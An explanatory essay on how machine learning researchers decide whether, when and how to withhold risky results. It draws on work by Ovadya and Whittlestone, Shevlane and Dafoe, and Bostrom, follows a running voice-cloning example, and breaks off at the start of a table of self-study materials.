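# Release training and publication norms in machine learning: how researchers learn when and how to withhold results

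## What is release training, and where did the idea come from?

Release training teaches researchers how to decide what to share, when and with whom, if other people could use a result to cause harm. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) named the idea in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research*. They wrote about machine learning, in which programs learn from data, and used voice cloning as their running example.

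Suppose a small university group has built a system that can imitate a speaker from a short recording. Translators and audio editors could use it, but so could a fraudster who wants to call someone in a relative's voice. With a conference deadline approaching, the group must choose whether to put its paper, code, recordings and working model online. Often nobody in such a group sees this as a choice, because machine learning has established norms for publishing.

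### How machine learning publishes

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews he conducted between 2019 and 2021 and describes how machine learning researchers usually publish. They send short papers, typically around eight pages, to a handful of international conferences, the best known being NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Reviewers judge the papers on scientific merit. Many authors also post the paper on arXiv, a public server for preprints (papers not yet reviewed), and upload their code to a site such as GitHub. If repeating the computation would be too expensive, colleagues also expect them to share the trained model, a file that contains the network's structure and its "weights", the very long list of numbers that training produced. Authors who assemble a new dataset generally share that too.

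The conferences are large and still growing. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025. Even journals rely on the conferences for an audience. Through its journal track, NeurIPS (2026) gave 88 papers that journals had already accepted a place at the conference so that more people would see them.

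NeurIPS's current handbook (2026) allows papers to be accepted after they have been posted as public preprints, so a paper can be online before any reviewer opens it. The voice-cloning group could therefore release its result before any outsider has considered the risks. Only the authors, their supervisor and perhaps their employer can consider the risks before then, which is the best structural reason for teaching them how.

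Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that openness spreads the benefits of research through society and lets other researchers criticise the work and build on it. Shevlane added a reason particular to the field. A trained model is its own best description, so readers need the model itself to verify that it performs as its makers claim. Researchers also have a career incentive to publish, since employers ask applicants for papers at the major conferences. Crootof (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms*, wrote that "early giants in the field" had consciously created the norm of openness, and researchers have defended it since, for instance in a backlash against the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* over its closed access. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warned that restricting publication could leave a few groups in control of how the technology develops,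 and could alarm the public by making advances look more threatening than they are.

The norm of sharing is stronger for papers than for the materials that come with them. Respondents to the survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) thought that researchers should almost always share methods and results, but that sharing code, training data and models should be encouraged, not required. In *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) observed that in practice few researchers or laboratories always publish a system that others can run, and that their reasons are often practical or commercial. Leaving part of a result unpublished was therefore already common, but researchers rarely did so because that part might hurt someone. Shevlane found that the field's publishing arrangements gave no specific role to risks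 to society.

NeurIPS has since given them one in its code of ethics, which tells authors to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards, such as making users accept a code of conduct first. In the same list, NeurIPS also tells authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, and to make code and weights accessible for outside scrutiny. It doesn't set a threshold for "high risk" or say which instruction takes priority, so the voice-cloning group could read the list in good faith and still not know whether to upload the model.

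### The proposal of 2019

The idea that machine learning might borrow precautions from other fields was a year old when Ovadya and Whittlestone took it up. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Miles Brundage and colleagues had asked whether some results should go through a risk assessment before publication to decide how openly to share them. They also asked whether researchers might share certain results only with organisations that meet standards of security and ethics. They pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields where assessment before publication was already the norm.

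Ovadya and Whittlestone tried to identify the parts such a system would need. They focused on synthetic media, meaning audio, video, images and text that software generates or manipulates, and looked at three areas where people already manage the risks of research.

Biosafety, the safe handling of infectious microorganisms, supplied the fullest list of practices. Laboratories have written procedures, a safety officer and outside audits. Specialist bodies assign microorganisms to risk levels, which range from level 1, where staff work on an open bench, to level 4, where they need airlocks and special clothing. Staff learn these practices "via peers/programs". Information security contributed coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before publishing. It also contributed the use of organisations as go-betweens. The third model was the institutional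 review board, a committee that vets research on human subjects. The board exempts proposals with minimal risk, expedites its review of slightly riskier ones and reviews the rest in full. It can also suspend a study it has already approved.

From these practices Ovadya and Whittlestone drew six components that machine learning might need:

- **Release options:** the different ways to release a result.
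- **Release rubric:** guidelines that say which form of release suits which kind of result.
- **Release rubric processes:** the way to evaluate an individual case.
- **Release coordination:** who decides, and who gets access.
- **Release training:** "how to learn processes/norms".
- **Release process entities:** the bodies that manage all of this.

They worked out only the first in detail, as an example. They gave training the single line above and did not say who would teach it, what a course would contain or how anyone would know whether it had worked. They also said it was outside the scope of a short paper to examine whether researchers in the other fields really follow these practices, and whether the practices do more good than harm there. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil-society groups together, similarly cautions in *Publication Norms for Responsible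 AI* that even in those older fields "the problem is not entirely solved". The case for release training therefore began as an analogy. The fact that biologists train their staff is a reason to study what that training achieves, but it does not show that the training works.

Three months later the idea had almost disappeared. In their second paper, Whittlestone and Ovadya reframed the scheme as five questions: what the options are, when to use each, what processes should govern the decision, who should take part, and who should manage and pay for it. Five of the scheme's six components have a counterpart among these questions, but training does not. They returned to learning only in their closing recommendation, which was to hold regular workshops at all the major conferences.

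They gave no reason for the omission, and it leaves a problem unsolved. In the first paper, they wanted outside experts to evaluate hazardous work so that the burden would not fall entirely on researchers who may lack the expertise. That seems right, since a specialist in speech synthesis has no particular knowledge of telephone fraud. But the experts would step in at the researchers' request, so someone in the laboratory must first notice that the case is unusual and know that there is someone to ask. At a minimum, release training could teach researchers how to recognise such a case, where to take it, and what choices remain open.

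### One result, many possible releases

Ovadya and Whittlestone sorted those choices by content, timing and distribution. They blamed the debate's polarisation on framing the options as only "publish" or "don't publish".

Content is what the group releases. At one extreme, the voice-cloning group publishes a finished program that anybody can run. It could instead publish source code, training data, or a trained model, and each of these can be more or less useful to a fraudster. For example, a model that needs an hour of someone's speech is less useful than one that needs ten seconds. The group could also publish only the paper, with more or less detail about the method. Ovadya and Whittlestone counted even ideas for harmful uses as content, so the group might report how closely the copies resemble the original voices but leave out a worked example of a scam.

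On timing, the group can release everything at once or set a date some months away, as security researchers often do. Here, the delay might give telephone companies time to make it harder to fake a caller's number. If a fixed date seems arbitrary, the group can withhold the model and reconsider every two months, or wait for an event, such as another team publishing the same technique. It can also stage the release, putting out increasingly powerful versions with time between them to watch for harm, as OpenAI did with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Delay is useful because access works like what Ovadya and Whittlestone call a ratchet. The group can still publish the model next year, but it cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied.

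Distribution concerns who receives the material. The group could post the model publicly without advertising it. Under controlled access, it would give the model only to people it has vetted or who have accepted conditions, and researchers who build detectors for cloned speech would be obvious candidates. Ovadya and Whittlestone also imagined a clearance system, in which an approved person may see everything at a given safety level, and informal communities that share a repository. Vetting takes a lot of work, and they noted that researchers who tried it often resorted to looking applicants up on Google.

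Biologists are now arguing for controlled access on a larger scale. *Scientists: AI Could Misuse Bio Data, Design Harmful Viruses* (Newsmax, 2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed rules that would control access to a narrow band of new and sensitive pathogen data and leave most biological data open. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, one of the authors, said that legitimate researchers should have the data, but nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

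Researchers can combine the three dimensions. The voice-cloning group might publish its paper now, give the model to detection researchers under an agreement, and decide about the code in six months. Readers would learn that the method works and roughly how, but for a while they couldn't check the claim themselves. This is a real scientific drawback, and a trained researcher should be able to state it.

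### Results and products

Companies also keep models to themselves, but this differs from researchers withholding results, as Ovadya and Whittlestone's examples illustrate. The researchers behind Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video in real time, published the technique but not the code. Three years later, nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Lyrebird offered voice cloning as a product but required users to speak particular phrases, so that they could not simply use a recording of somebody else. The company Synthesia worked only with clients it had vetted closely.

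The Face2Face researchers withheld part of a scientific result, which may have kept colleagues from testing or extending it. Lyrebird and Synthesia, by contrast, set terms for customers. A seller that runs a model on its own computers can also control how people use it. Shevlane recounts that when OpenAI made GPT-3 its first commercial product in 2020, it set rules for users, monitored what they did and could step in to stop misuse. Researchers who publish a paper give up that control, because others can then use its ideas and owe only a citation.

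A company that expects to earn money from a model has a reason to keep the weights private even if the model is harmless, so the number of closed commercial models is weak evidence that researchers have become more careful. But in machine learning, the same model can be both the evidence for a paper and a commercial product, as GPT-3 was. Crootof called the resulting difficulty the pretext problem, meaning that an organisation may overstate a risk to excuse secrecy that benefits it. She wanted researchers to be open about what a system can do and why they are withholding it, so that others can judge whether the reasons are credible. Whittlestone and Ovadya looked to established procedures and institutions for the same protection. Under either approach, researchers who withhold something have to give reasons that stand up to public scrutiny, which few technical degrees teach them to do.

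### Two ways to learn a norm

A publication norm is a research community's shared expectation about what its members should publish and how. People can learn one formally, through a course, workshop or exercise, or informally, from supervisors, colleagues, reviewers and well-known cases in the field. The term "peers/programs" in the biosafety list covers both ways of learning.

Machine learning researchers learn openness in the second way. According to Shevlane, the first author of a paper is often a junior researcher who did most of the work, and the last author is the senior researcher who supervised it. The junior author sees the preprint posted and then the code released, and finds that reviewers respond well to a link to the code. After two or three papers, the junior author sees this as the normal way to publish.

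Caution can spread the same way. Crootof listed several groups that withheld their own models after OpenAI's decision on GPT-2, at least one of them partly because of OpenAI's argument. She expected public criticism of weak excuses to clarify the norm and help researchers internalise it. A contributor to MIT Technology Review, writing about deepfake tools, wanted people to praise careful developers and call out negligent ones, "even if they are our investees, coworkers, friends, or family".

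Informal learning, though, requires something to observe. A doctoral student will watch many preprints go online and may never see anyone decide against posting one. Supervisors pass on their own habits, and in an open field they mostly publish. A famous case is less helpful when half the field thinks the decision was wrong. A course can reach students before their first hard case and cover situations their laboratory has never faced, but its lessons may not last long in a group where nobody else applies them. Crootof's suggestion combined elements of informal learning and coursework. She wanted the whole research community to work regularly through "Black Mirror" scenarios, exercises in imagining how a technology could go wrong that are named after the television series, until doing so became second nature.

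## How can a researcher judge whether a result should be withheld?

The voice-cloning group can start by asking what a stranger would gain from each thing it might publish. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information will cause harm, and Ovadya and Whittlestone described three such hazards in machine learning. A product hazard is finished software that people can misuse as is. It matters most for people with too little technical skill or motivation to build the tool themselves. A data hazard is detailed material, such as code or a trained model, that helps people who can program but lack access to good researchers. An attention hazard arises when research points somebody to an idea, for instance that a cloned voice would make a phone scam more convincing.

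For the voice-cloning group, a free app would be a product hazard and the model file a data hazard. A press release about fraud could be an attention hazard even if the group released nothing else. The remedies can conflict. Not telling journalists about misuse limits the attention hazard, but telephone companies may not make caller numbers harder to fake until the public starts to worry. It would therefore be a mistake to teach researchers never to mention misuse.

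### From a result to a harm

Ovadya and Whittlestone divided the path from a capability to real damage into awareness, deployment and sustained use.

Awareness means that someone with bad intentions knows about the capability and believes it would help. A group that already spreads edited voice clips will notice a paper on voice cloning sooner than one that doesn't. A scammer may also have to persuade a boss that the new method is worth the money, which is easier if a respected laboratory has demonstrated it.

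Deployment depends on practical obstacles. The scammers need somebody skilled enough to reproduce the system from what the group has published, and they may have to remove a watermark or a consent check. If they already run a phone scam, they can use a cloned voice in it without changing anything else. Sustained use depends on whether the method makes money and whether the scammers can tell that it does. If banks catch most of the calls, the scammers may give up.

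Ovadya and Whittlestone argued that a technique nobody has misused so far could be anywhere on this path. They were responding to researchers who sometimes argue that the lack of misuse shows a technique is safe. Their example was Face2Face, where the lack of an easy-to-use product made harmful use much less likely. Such an obstacle can disappear, as it did for synthetic photographs of faces. Researchers had been able to make fairly good ones for well over a year before websites let anyone generate a face instantly. People who ran fake accounts had been using photographs of real people, which a reverse image search could expose, so they could easily switch to generated faces. The voice-cloning group needs to know which of the remaining obstacles its release would remove.

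*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) offers a broader checklist. "Forbidden knowledge" means knowledge too dangerous to share freely because of what people could do with it. The criteria are how large the harm could be, how soon it could happen, how easily people can get the knowledge, how much skill they need, and whether anyone would foresee or notice the misuse. Further questions, taken from Crootof, include whether the harm is permanent, whether investigators could trace its source, and whether anyone could put it right.

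The checklist gives no weights or threshold, so it helps a group describe a case more than decide it. Hagendorff's own examples show how far judgements can differ. The makers of Pluribus, a program that beat professional poker players, published an outline of the algorithm but withheld the program to protect the game and the companies that host it online. Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who trained a network to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces, published their findings because they thought silence would deprive people of the chance to protect themselves and legislators of the chance to act. They also hoped that societies with little privacy left would be well educated and tolerant. Hagendorff thought this hope might sound naive, given the political climate, and advised more caution in publishing such work. The sexual orientation study looks much worse than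 Pluribus on Hagendorff's criteria, yet the poker researchers were more cautious about what they released.

### Four difficulties

Even a group that knows the path to harm can misjudge its own paper. Ovadya and Whittlestone named four reasons.

The composition problem is that two pieces of research that seem harmless separately can be dangerous together. A voice-cloning method and a program that holds fluent conversations might each pass review, and somebody could then combine them into an automatic scam caller. The slow drip problem is that research often advances in small steps. If each paper shortens the recording a voice cloner needs by a few minutes, no single paper stands out as the one to withhold.

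The conflation problem arises when the capability a field legitimately pursues is also the one that can be used for harm. Dialogue researchers, for example, want software that talks convincingly, and such software can support people or manipulate them on a large scale. The defector problem is that if some groups agree to hold back, those that ignore the agreement gain a competitive edge.

A group can partly deal with slow drip by assessing its paper's whole line of research. Composition is harder to deal with because nobody knows what others will publish next year. Choosing a different topic cannot solve conflation, so the group has to look for a form of release that favours the good uses.

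Researchers most often raise the defector problem, that someone else will publish a result if they don't, as an excuse. Hagendorff answered that good conduct is contagious and that breakthroughs are not inevitable, so someone else only might publish it. The second point is sound, but the evidence for contagion is thinner. The studies Hagendorff cited include work on how solar panels and sustainable diets spread, a different setting from a laboratory rushing to meet a conference deadline. Ovadya and Whittlestone made a more modest claim, that release practices could still reduce harm substantially if they slow the spread of misuse. On that view, a six-month delay has some value even if a rival publishes soon afterward.

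### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

A paper on voice cloning may help both fraudsters who clone voices and banks that try to detect the clones. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) set out what determines whether publishing a result helps attackers or defenders more. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out benefits other than defense, such as scientific progress and economic growth. A result could therefore help attackers more than defenders and still be worth publishing.

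The main question about attackers is whether they would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. If so, publication adds little. It also adds little if they can't use the result. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. The zone differs for each part of a release. A new insight helps strong teams that had narrowly missed it, code helps weaker teams that could not have written it from the paper, and trained weights help people who can't afford the computing needed to train the model.

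Researchers should apply the same test to defenders, who may also already know about the danger. If they don't, publication helps only to the extent that somebody works on a fix, a good fix exists, and it reaches the people at risk.

Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately excluded the consideration that another research group will soon publish the same thing. They wanted researchers to ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good question for anyone writing a norm, but it is less satisfying for a single group facing a rival's imminent preprint, because that group bears the disadvantages of withholding whether or not others also withhold.

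The case for openness is strongest in software. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. Security researchers have based their disclosure deadlines on these facts, which support publication once the maker has had time to prepare a patch.

Biology is different because a fix may not exist. Scientists can learn how to make a new virus without learning how to vaccinate against it, and there is still no vaccine for HIV. Even when a fix exists, it may spread slowly. In 2003 a computer security researcher followed his field's customs and published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. Locks can't be updated automatically as software can, so the only complete fix was to replace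 them, building by building.

Shevlane and Dafoe thought the debate over AI had made a similar mistake. OpenAI used a term from computer security when it called its staged release of GPT-2 "an experiment in responsible disclosure". One of two students who rebuilt the model then criticised the delay of several months, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

They judged AI to be more like the locks, because AI systems imitate things that people do, so their misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. When criminals faked a chief executive's voice by telephone, they exploited the way people recognise one another by voice, which nobody can patch. Software that detects fakes gives only limited protection. In tests of Grover, a program that writes false news articles, the articles that slipped past a detector were harder to catch afterwards unless the detector trained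 on many of them. A detector for cloned voices might also require someone to monitor private calls, and would sometimes flag real people. The defenders are often large technology companies with many AI researchers of their own, who may not need the published paper.

They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They based this on argument and examples and did not measure misuse. The conclusion also depends on what a system attacks. Hagendorff listed automated searches for software flaws among the sensitive kinds of machine learning, and programmers can patch those flaws. A course should teach researchers which questions to ask, since the answer for cloned voices may not hold for a tool that finds bugs.

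### A worked example

In an invented example, the voice-cloning group withholds its method. Forty attackers find it anyway, and existing defences stop 20% of them, so 32 succeed. If the group publishes, 70 attackers have the method, but banks and telephone companies also learn from the paper and stop 50% of them, so 35 succeed. Slightly more attackers succeed after publication, even though defences are much better.

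The group can calculate how effective defences would have to be for publication to be the better choice. With 70 attackers, fewer than 32 must succeed, so defences must stop more than about 54% of them (1 − 32/70). The group had expected 50%, so underestimating other people's future defences by less than five percentage points would be enough to reverse the decision.

That threshold depends on how many attackers would have found the method on their own. The table varies this number and keeps everything else the same.

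| Attackers who find the method without publication | Attackers who succeed if the group withholds it | Share that defences must stop before publication is better |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 66% |
| 40 | 32 | 54% |
| 50 | 40 | 43% |
| 60 | 48 | 31% |

The bottom row resembles a software flaw that most attackers would find on their own, so even a mediocre fix justifies publication. For a pathogen with no remedy, defences might still stop only 20% of attackers after publication, so 56 of the 70 attackers in the example would succeed.

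The most important input is the share of attacks that defences will stop after publication. A group that puts this share between 30% and 70% should expect between 21 and 49 successful attacks. The figure for withholding lies well inside that range, so more arithmetic won't show which choice is better. The group needs to talk to somebody who knows what banks can detect and how quickly they would install defences.

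Even specialists have trouble estimating numbers like these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to examine how analysts estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse of AI. Their models need similar inputs, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success, though the paper is not about publication. Tests can show that an AI system has a capability, but they are a poor guide to how likely people are to use it or how much harm they would do. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom establish what the AI contributed. Experts can supply estimates, but they struggle to calibrate them without earlier data.

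Jackson and colleagues also warned that most current models treat their inputs as independent, which is rarely justified. The invented example has the same flaw. A clearer paper would attract more attackers but also improve the defences, so the group cannot adjust one figure without adjusting the other. The example also assumes that every attack does equal harm.

The example may be most useful for showing that the group has more than two options. Suppose it gives the method privately to banks and telephone companies. If nothing leaks and defences still improve enough to stop 50% of attackers, only 20 of the 40 succeed, fewer than if the group had published or stayed silent. Even if leaks raised the number of attackers to 50 and the smaller circle of defenders stopped only 40%, 30 would succeed. Shevlane and Dafoe likewise wanted researchers to compare the full range of release options.

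### When several groups have the same result

So far the group has decided as if nobody else had the result. In a crowded field, several laboratories may reach it within months of each other, and each can publish without asking the others. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when each laboratory can decide alone, too much gets published, even if everyone means well.

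Suppose the result should stay private, and each group has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish it. If n groups decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 41% for five groups and 65% for ten.

This happens because the most optimistic group decides for everybody. Bostrom and colleagues compared it to an auction, where the winner tends to be the bidder who has most overestimated the prize. Their historical cases include the hydrogen bomb, whose mechanism was known to perhaps four governments until the late 1970s. Each had chosen to keep it secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced the mechanism together and published it. Their decision overrode those of the governments, though Bostrom and colleagues thought it might be too soon to say whether publishing was a mistake.

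The 41% and 65% figures hold only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Machine learning groups read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. If all ten groups always made the same judgment, the chance of a wrongful publication would stay at 10%. The figure for ten groups in a real field presumably lies between 10% and 65%, but nobody has measured it.

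The same mathematics produces the opposite error when any one party can block a release. If a harmless paper needs the consent of five reviewers, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting, the chance that it stays unpublished is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues treated such vetoes as the same problem in reverse. A laboratory that responds to the curse by giving more and more people a veto will therefore end up with needless secrecy.

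They suggested several remedies. The groups could share their evidence and reasoning, although when a result is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. Each group could also demand stronger grounds before acting. In their model, where the typical error in estimating the benefit is 1, each of two agents should act only if it estimates a benefit of at least 0.54, and each of four agents only if it estimates at least 1. They doubted that people could do this calculation in practice. A simpler approach is to follow an existing institution or take a majority vote. A group that cannot contact the others can imagine the vote and publish only if it thinks most of them would agree. Researchers can still argue that the majority is wrong, as long as they don't act on that view alone.

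Bostrom and colleagues raised the main objection to this themselves. Much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whose contemporaries would have voted them down, and it is "not at all clear" that conformity would have improved history. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues further that people already face strong pressure to conform, such as loyalty to friends and the threat of losing funding, and that those who want restraint should argue from specific harms. The post makes an exception for areas such as weapons technology, where people widely understand the danger. But machine learning researchers often disagree about whether a result is dangerous, and that disagreement causes the curse.

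In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) thought the curse mattered most for rare disasters, weakly regulated areas and new technologies, where society has not yet built protections against individual mistakes. In other areas, many institutions already catch these mistakes. A chemist who is too hopeful about a malaria drug does little harm, because years of testing follow. The voice-cloning group's preprint would go online with no later check, so the group has reason to seek a second opinion from outside. The same caution would be excessive for an ordinary improvement to a translation system.

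### Putting the judgement on record

A group that has considered all this must still reach a decision that others can check. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes a procedure for this as part of a larger code of practice. The code covers research that makes claims about the safety of AI systems, so voice-cloning research would fall outside it, but other researchers could use the same procedure.

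Navaie sets out four levels of disclosure. At level 0, everything is public. At level 1, researchers publish but remove sensitive parts such as weights or the details of an attack. At level 2, they give the sensitive material to vetted outsiders. At level 3, they announce that something exists and release it later, when the risk has fallen or protections are in place. Level 1 limits content, level 2 limits who receives it and level 3 limits timing, so although Navaie calls the levels a ladder, a group might reasonably want all three restrictions at once.

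For each restriction, a committee has to complete and sign a template with five parts:

- who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale
- how plausible the harm is and how large it would be
- whether redaction, aggregation or controlled access could reduce it
- which disclosure level applies
- a date or condition for looking at the decision again

If any part is missing, the committee has a reason to refuse the restriction. The committee includes at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no link to the study, and an outside expert in the field. A company may replace the outside expert with an internal safety team if the knowledge is proprietary, but the more serious safety claims still require a named external reviewer. Claims that would justify putting a system into use require a standing body that keeps minutes.

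The members sign a public log entry that lists the kinds of material withheld, the level and the review date. Anyone may appeal on the grounds that the restriction is too broad, the committee was not independent enough, or the review date has passed. A new committee hears the appeal, and at least half its members must have had no part in the original decision.

This procedure would make it harder to use safety as a pretext for secrecy. It protects less against reckless publication, because the committee meets only when someone wants to restrict something. A group that never notices a danger can publish without a hearing, and so can the most optimistic of ten laboratories. The template also has no line for what defenders would lose or whether attackers would find the method anyway, though these inputs decided the worked example. A log entry can itself be an attention hazard. Navaie holds that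 researchers can disclose a restriction and the basic reason for it without defeating the restriction. That is plausible for model weights but less so when the dangerous part is the idea.

Navaie tested part of the wider code by scoring eight influential papers on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend) against its eight principles. A second person scored three of the papers, and the two sets of scores agreed in 83% of 24 cases. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.79 out of a possible 1. Navaie chose the papers by hand, one author did most of the scoring, and the overlap was small, so the exercise only suggests that two people can apply the scoring guide in much the same way. It did not involve a committee deciding what to withhold.

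Nobody has yet shown that papers with higher scores are more reliable, or that adopting the code changes what researchers do. Navaie plans four more stages, from adding scorers to a trial in which a conference, funder or laboratory adopts the code for some projects and compares them with others. None of these stages, as described, would test whether committees that use the template make better decisions about what to withhold than researchers who decide alone.

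## What training has been proposed for machine learning researchers, and what exists?

Navaie's procedure depends on researchers being able to recognise a hazard in their own work. Since 2018, several groups have suggested how researchers might learn this, most of them as a small part of a larger reform. Their suggestions range from a pair of research questions to a plan for changing what engineering students learn.

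### From open questions to a curriculum

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and colleagues listed education first among their ideas for a "culture of responsibility". They asked which formal and informal ways of teaching scientists and engineers about responsible use work best, and how to fit them into the education of AI researchers. These were research questions, and the paper did not specify who would teach or whether attendance would be required. Brundage and colleagues thought that responsible disclosure, alongside better security and greater awareness of threats, could reduce the risk from less capable attackers, though they expected that some researchers would not comply and that well-resourced attackers could steal code.

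The Montreal AI Ethics Institute (2020), a non-profit research group, went a little further in a report for the Partnership on AI. It held two workshops and made six recommendations, including expert panels to guide publication decisions and compulsory statements of a paper's social impact. The Institute worried that authors would write these statements after finishing the work, just to avoid rejection, so it called for an "educational push" early in researchers' careers. Because newcomers tend to copy experienced colleagues, it wanted senior researchers in universities and companies to guide them in research ethics, norms and standards. It wrote of making such efforts "necessary" but did not say what would happen to a researcher who skipped them.

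The Institute did not explain who would prepare these senior researchers to teach. Its discussion of the drawbacks of stricter norms came closer to a good argument for formal teaching. Researchers are likely to break norms they have never heard of, and the Institute expected this to hurt newcomers most in countries where AI research is just beginning. A course open to anyone would reduce that disadvantage.

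The Institute also sketched a calculation for peer review that would make a good classroom exercise. Each risk has a weight for how dangerous it is, and each reviewer scores its likelihood from 0 to 5. The reviewer multiplies each score by the risk's weight and adds up the results, and the conference averages the reviewers' totals. A paper whose average is above a set threshold might be rejected, discussed by outside experts, or subjected to stricter conditions.

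Suppose fraud has a weight of 5 and loss of privacy a weight of 2. One reviewer of the voice-cloning paper scores their likelihoods at 4 and 1, for a total of 22. Another scores them at 1 and 2, for a total of 9. The average is 15.5, so the paper passes if the threshold is 16, even though one reviewer thinks fraud is very likely. Students would learn more from asking why the reviewers disagree about fraud than from calculating the average.

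Six more recommendations followed in Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), after two years of meetings with researchers and others. Some researchers had said that social consequences were not their job. Others felt responsible but did not know what to do. The Partnership addressed two recommendations to each of three groups:

- **Researchers** should report more about their work, including its possible consequences, and make discussion of those consequences normal.
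- **Research leaders** should review consequences earlier in a project and commend people who identify harmful ones.
- **Conferences and journals** should assess how well authors have thought about consequences, and set up a separate review to decide what to do about risky papers.

The Partnership on AI expected researchers to learn to anticipate harm through practice rather than a course, and compared the skill to a muscle that grows stronger with exercise. Researchers would hold seminars on their own projects, question their advisers and work with people from other disciplines. These activities would be voluntary unless a laboratory or conference required them.

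The Partnership's most teachable advice was to concentrate on what a paper adds. If every voice-cloning paper said that cloned voices make fraud easier, readers would learn nothing from the repetition. It would be more useful to explain what changes when the system needs ten seconds of speech instead of a minute. The Partnership also wanted authors to report how much computing power they used, because this indicates what an attacker would have to spend to train a similar model.

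The Partnership suggested that researchers who make a small advance could write a short statement and cite somebody else's fuller discussion. This is a reasonable way to save time, but it doesn't address the slow drip problem, in which a series of small advances adds up to a dangerous one. The Partnership recognised that a minor improvement might push a harmful technology past a tipping point, and left such papers to the separate review. A course would have to teach that exception along with the rule.

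The Partnership added a list of resources for researchers who did not know where to start. The list included NeurIPS's paper checklist, two guides to writing impact statements, Microsoft's guide to modelling harms, and introductions to design fiction, in which people imagine future products to explore their effects. The Partnership did not necessarily endorse everything on the list.

*ETHICS WHITEPAPER* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024) is a reference guide for people who work with large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It lists do's and don'ts for each stage of a project, from planning to release. A shorter companion paper, *The Only Way is Ethics* (2024), explains that the team searched two collections of research papers, then added and removed sources using their own judgement. The guide is a voluntary self-study resource intended for practitioners and for people who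 evaluate others' work.

Only a small part of the guide covers the decision to withhold. Ungless and colleagues advised developers to audit a model before release, give it first to trusted researchers, and then widen access gradually while monitoring for new risks. Their general rule that "the release process should be staged" would delay a harmless translation model as much as a voice cloner, so readers still need to judge which results call for a staged release. Ungless and colleagues acknowledged that adopting a code of ethics or a ready-made toolkit is not enough, because neither is effective unless people reflect on ethics.

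In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026), Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at New York University, and Vincent Boulanin, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), proposed four steps. They put education first because they thought the other three depended on it. Those were to reward risk assessment, limit the spread of high-risk material and agree on uses that roboticists should not support. One of their examples of open robotics work used in weapons was Betaflight, open-source software for controlling drones, which Ukrainian manufacturers now use in drones that explode on their targets.

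Under one proposal, universities would offer courses on responsible research and also discuss misuse and cybersecurity in core robotics courses, because students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. For example, a lecturer explaining how a robot navigates by camera could point out that the same software might guide a surveillance drone or a drone strike. Every student on the core course would hear this, including those who would not have chosen an ethics class. Robotics teachers, researchers and professionals would learn about these issues first, from free teaching materials and workshops at conferences and universities.

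Righetti and Boulanin thought individuals and universities could do this fairly easily, without national or international coordination. That seems optimistic, since each lecturer would have to find time in a full course for a subject they may never have studied, and Righetti and Boulanin did not specify hours, exercises or a way to assess students. Their plan is still the most complete of the five because it identifies the learners, the teachers, the setting and the order of steps.

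### What researchers can already use

According to Righetti and Boulanin, most technical universities offer no dedicated classes on responsible research and do not make students aware of this technology's dual-use risks. They relied on papers from 2019 and 2021, which cannot show what universities teach in 2026. Neither they nor the Partnership surveyed online research-integrity courses, AI safety fellowships or induction for new laboratory staff. All of these may include relevant teaching, so the size of the gap in training is unknown.

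Course titles are a poor guide to whether a course covers withholding results. The Partnership on AI distinguished three subjects that people often confuse: research integrity, which concerns honest and reproducible findings; research ethics, which usually concerns how researchers treat participants, personal data and workers who label data; and the eventual effects of a result on society. A student could therefore complete a thorough integrity course without ever considering whether to withhold a result. The Partnership also counted posting preprints and sharing code as part of research integrity, so such a course might strengthen the habit of publishing everything.

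The proposals mostly point researchers to materials they can use on their own. For example, Kaffee and colleagues wrote a dual-use checklist for natural language processing researchers, which Ungless and colleagues recommended, and the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has an ethics checklist. The European Commission has published instructions for completing an ethics self-assessment. The table compares some of these materials.

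| Material | Intended users | Coverage of withholding |
|---|---|---|
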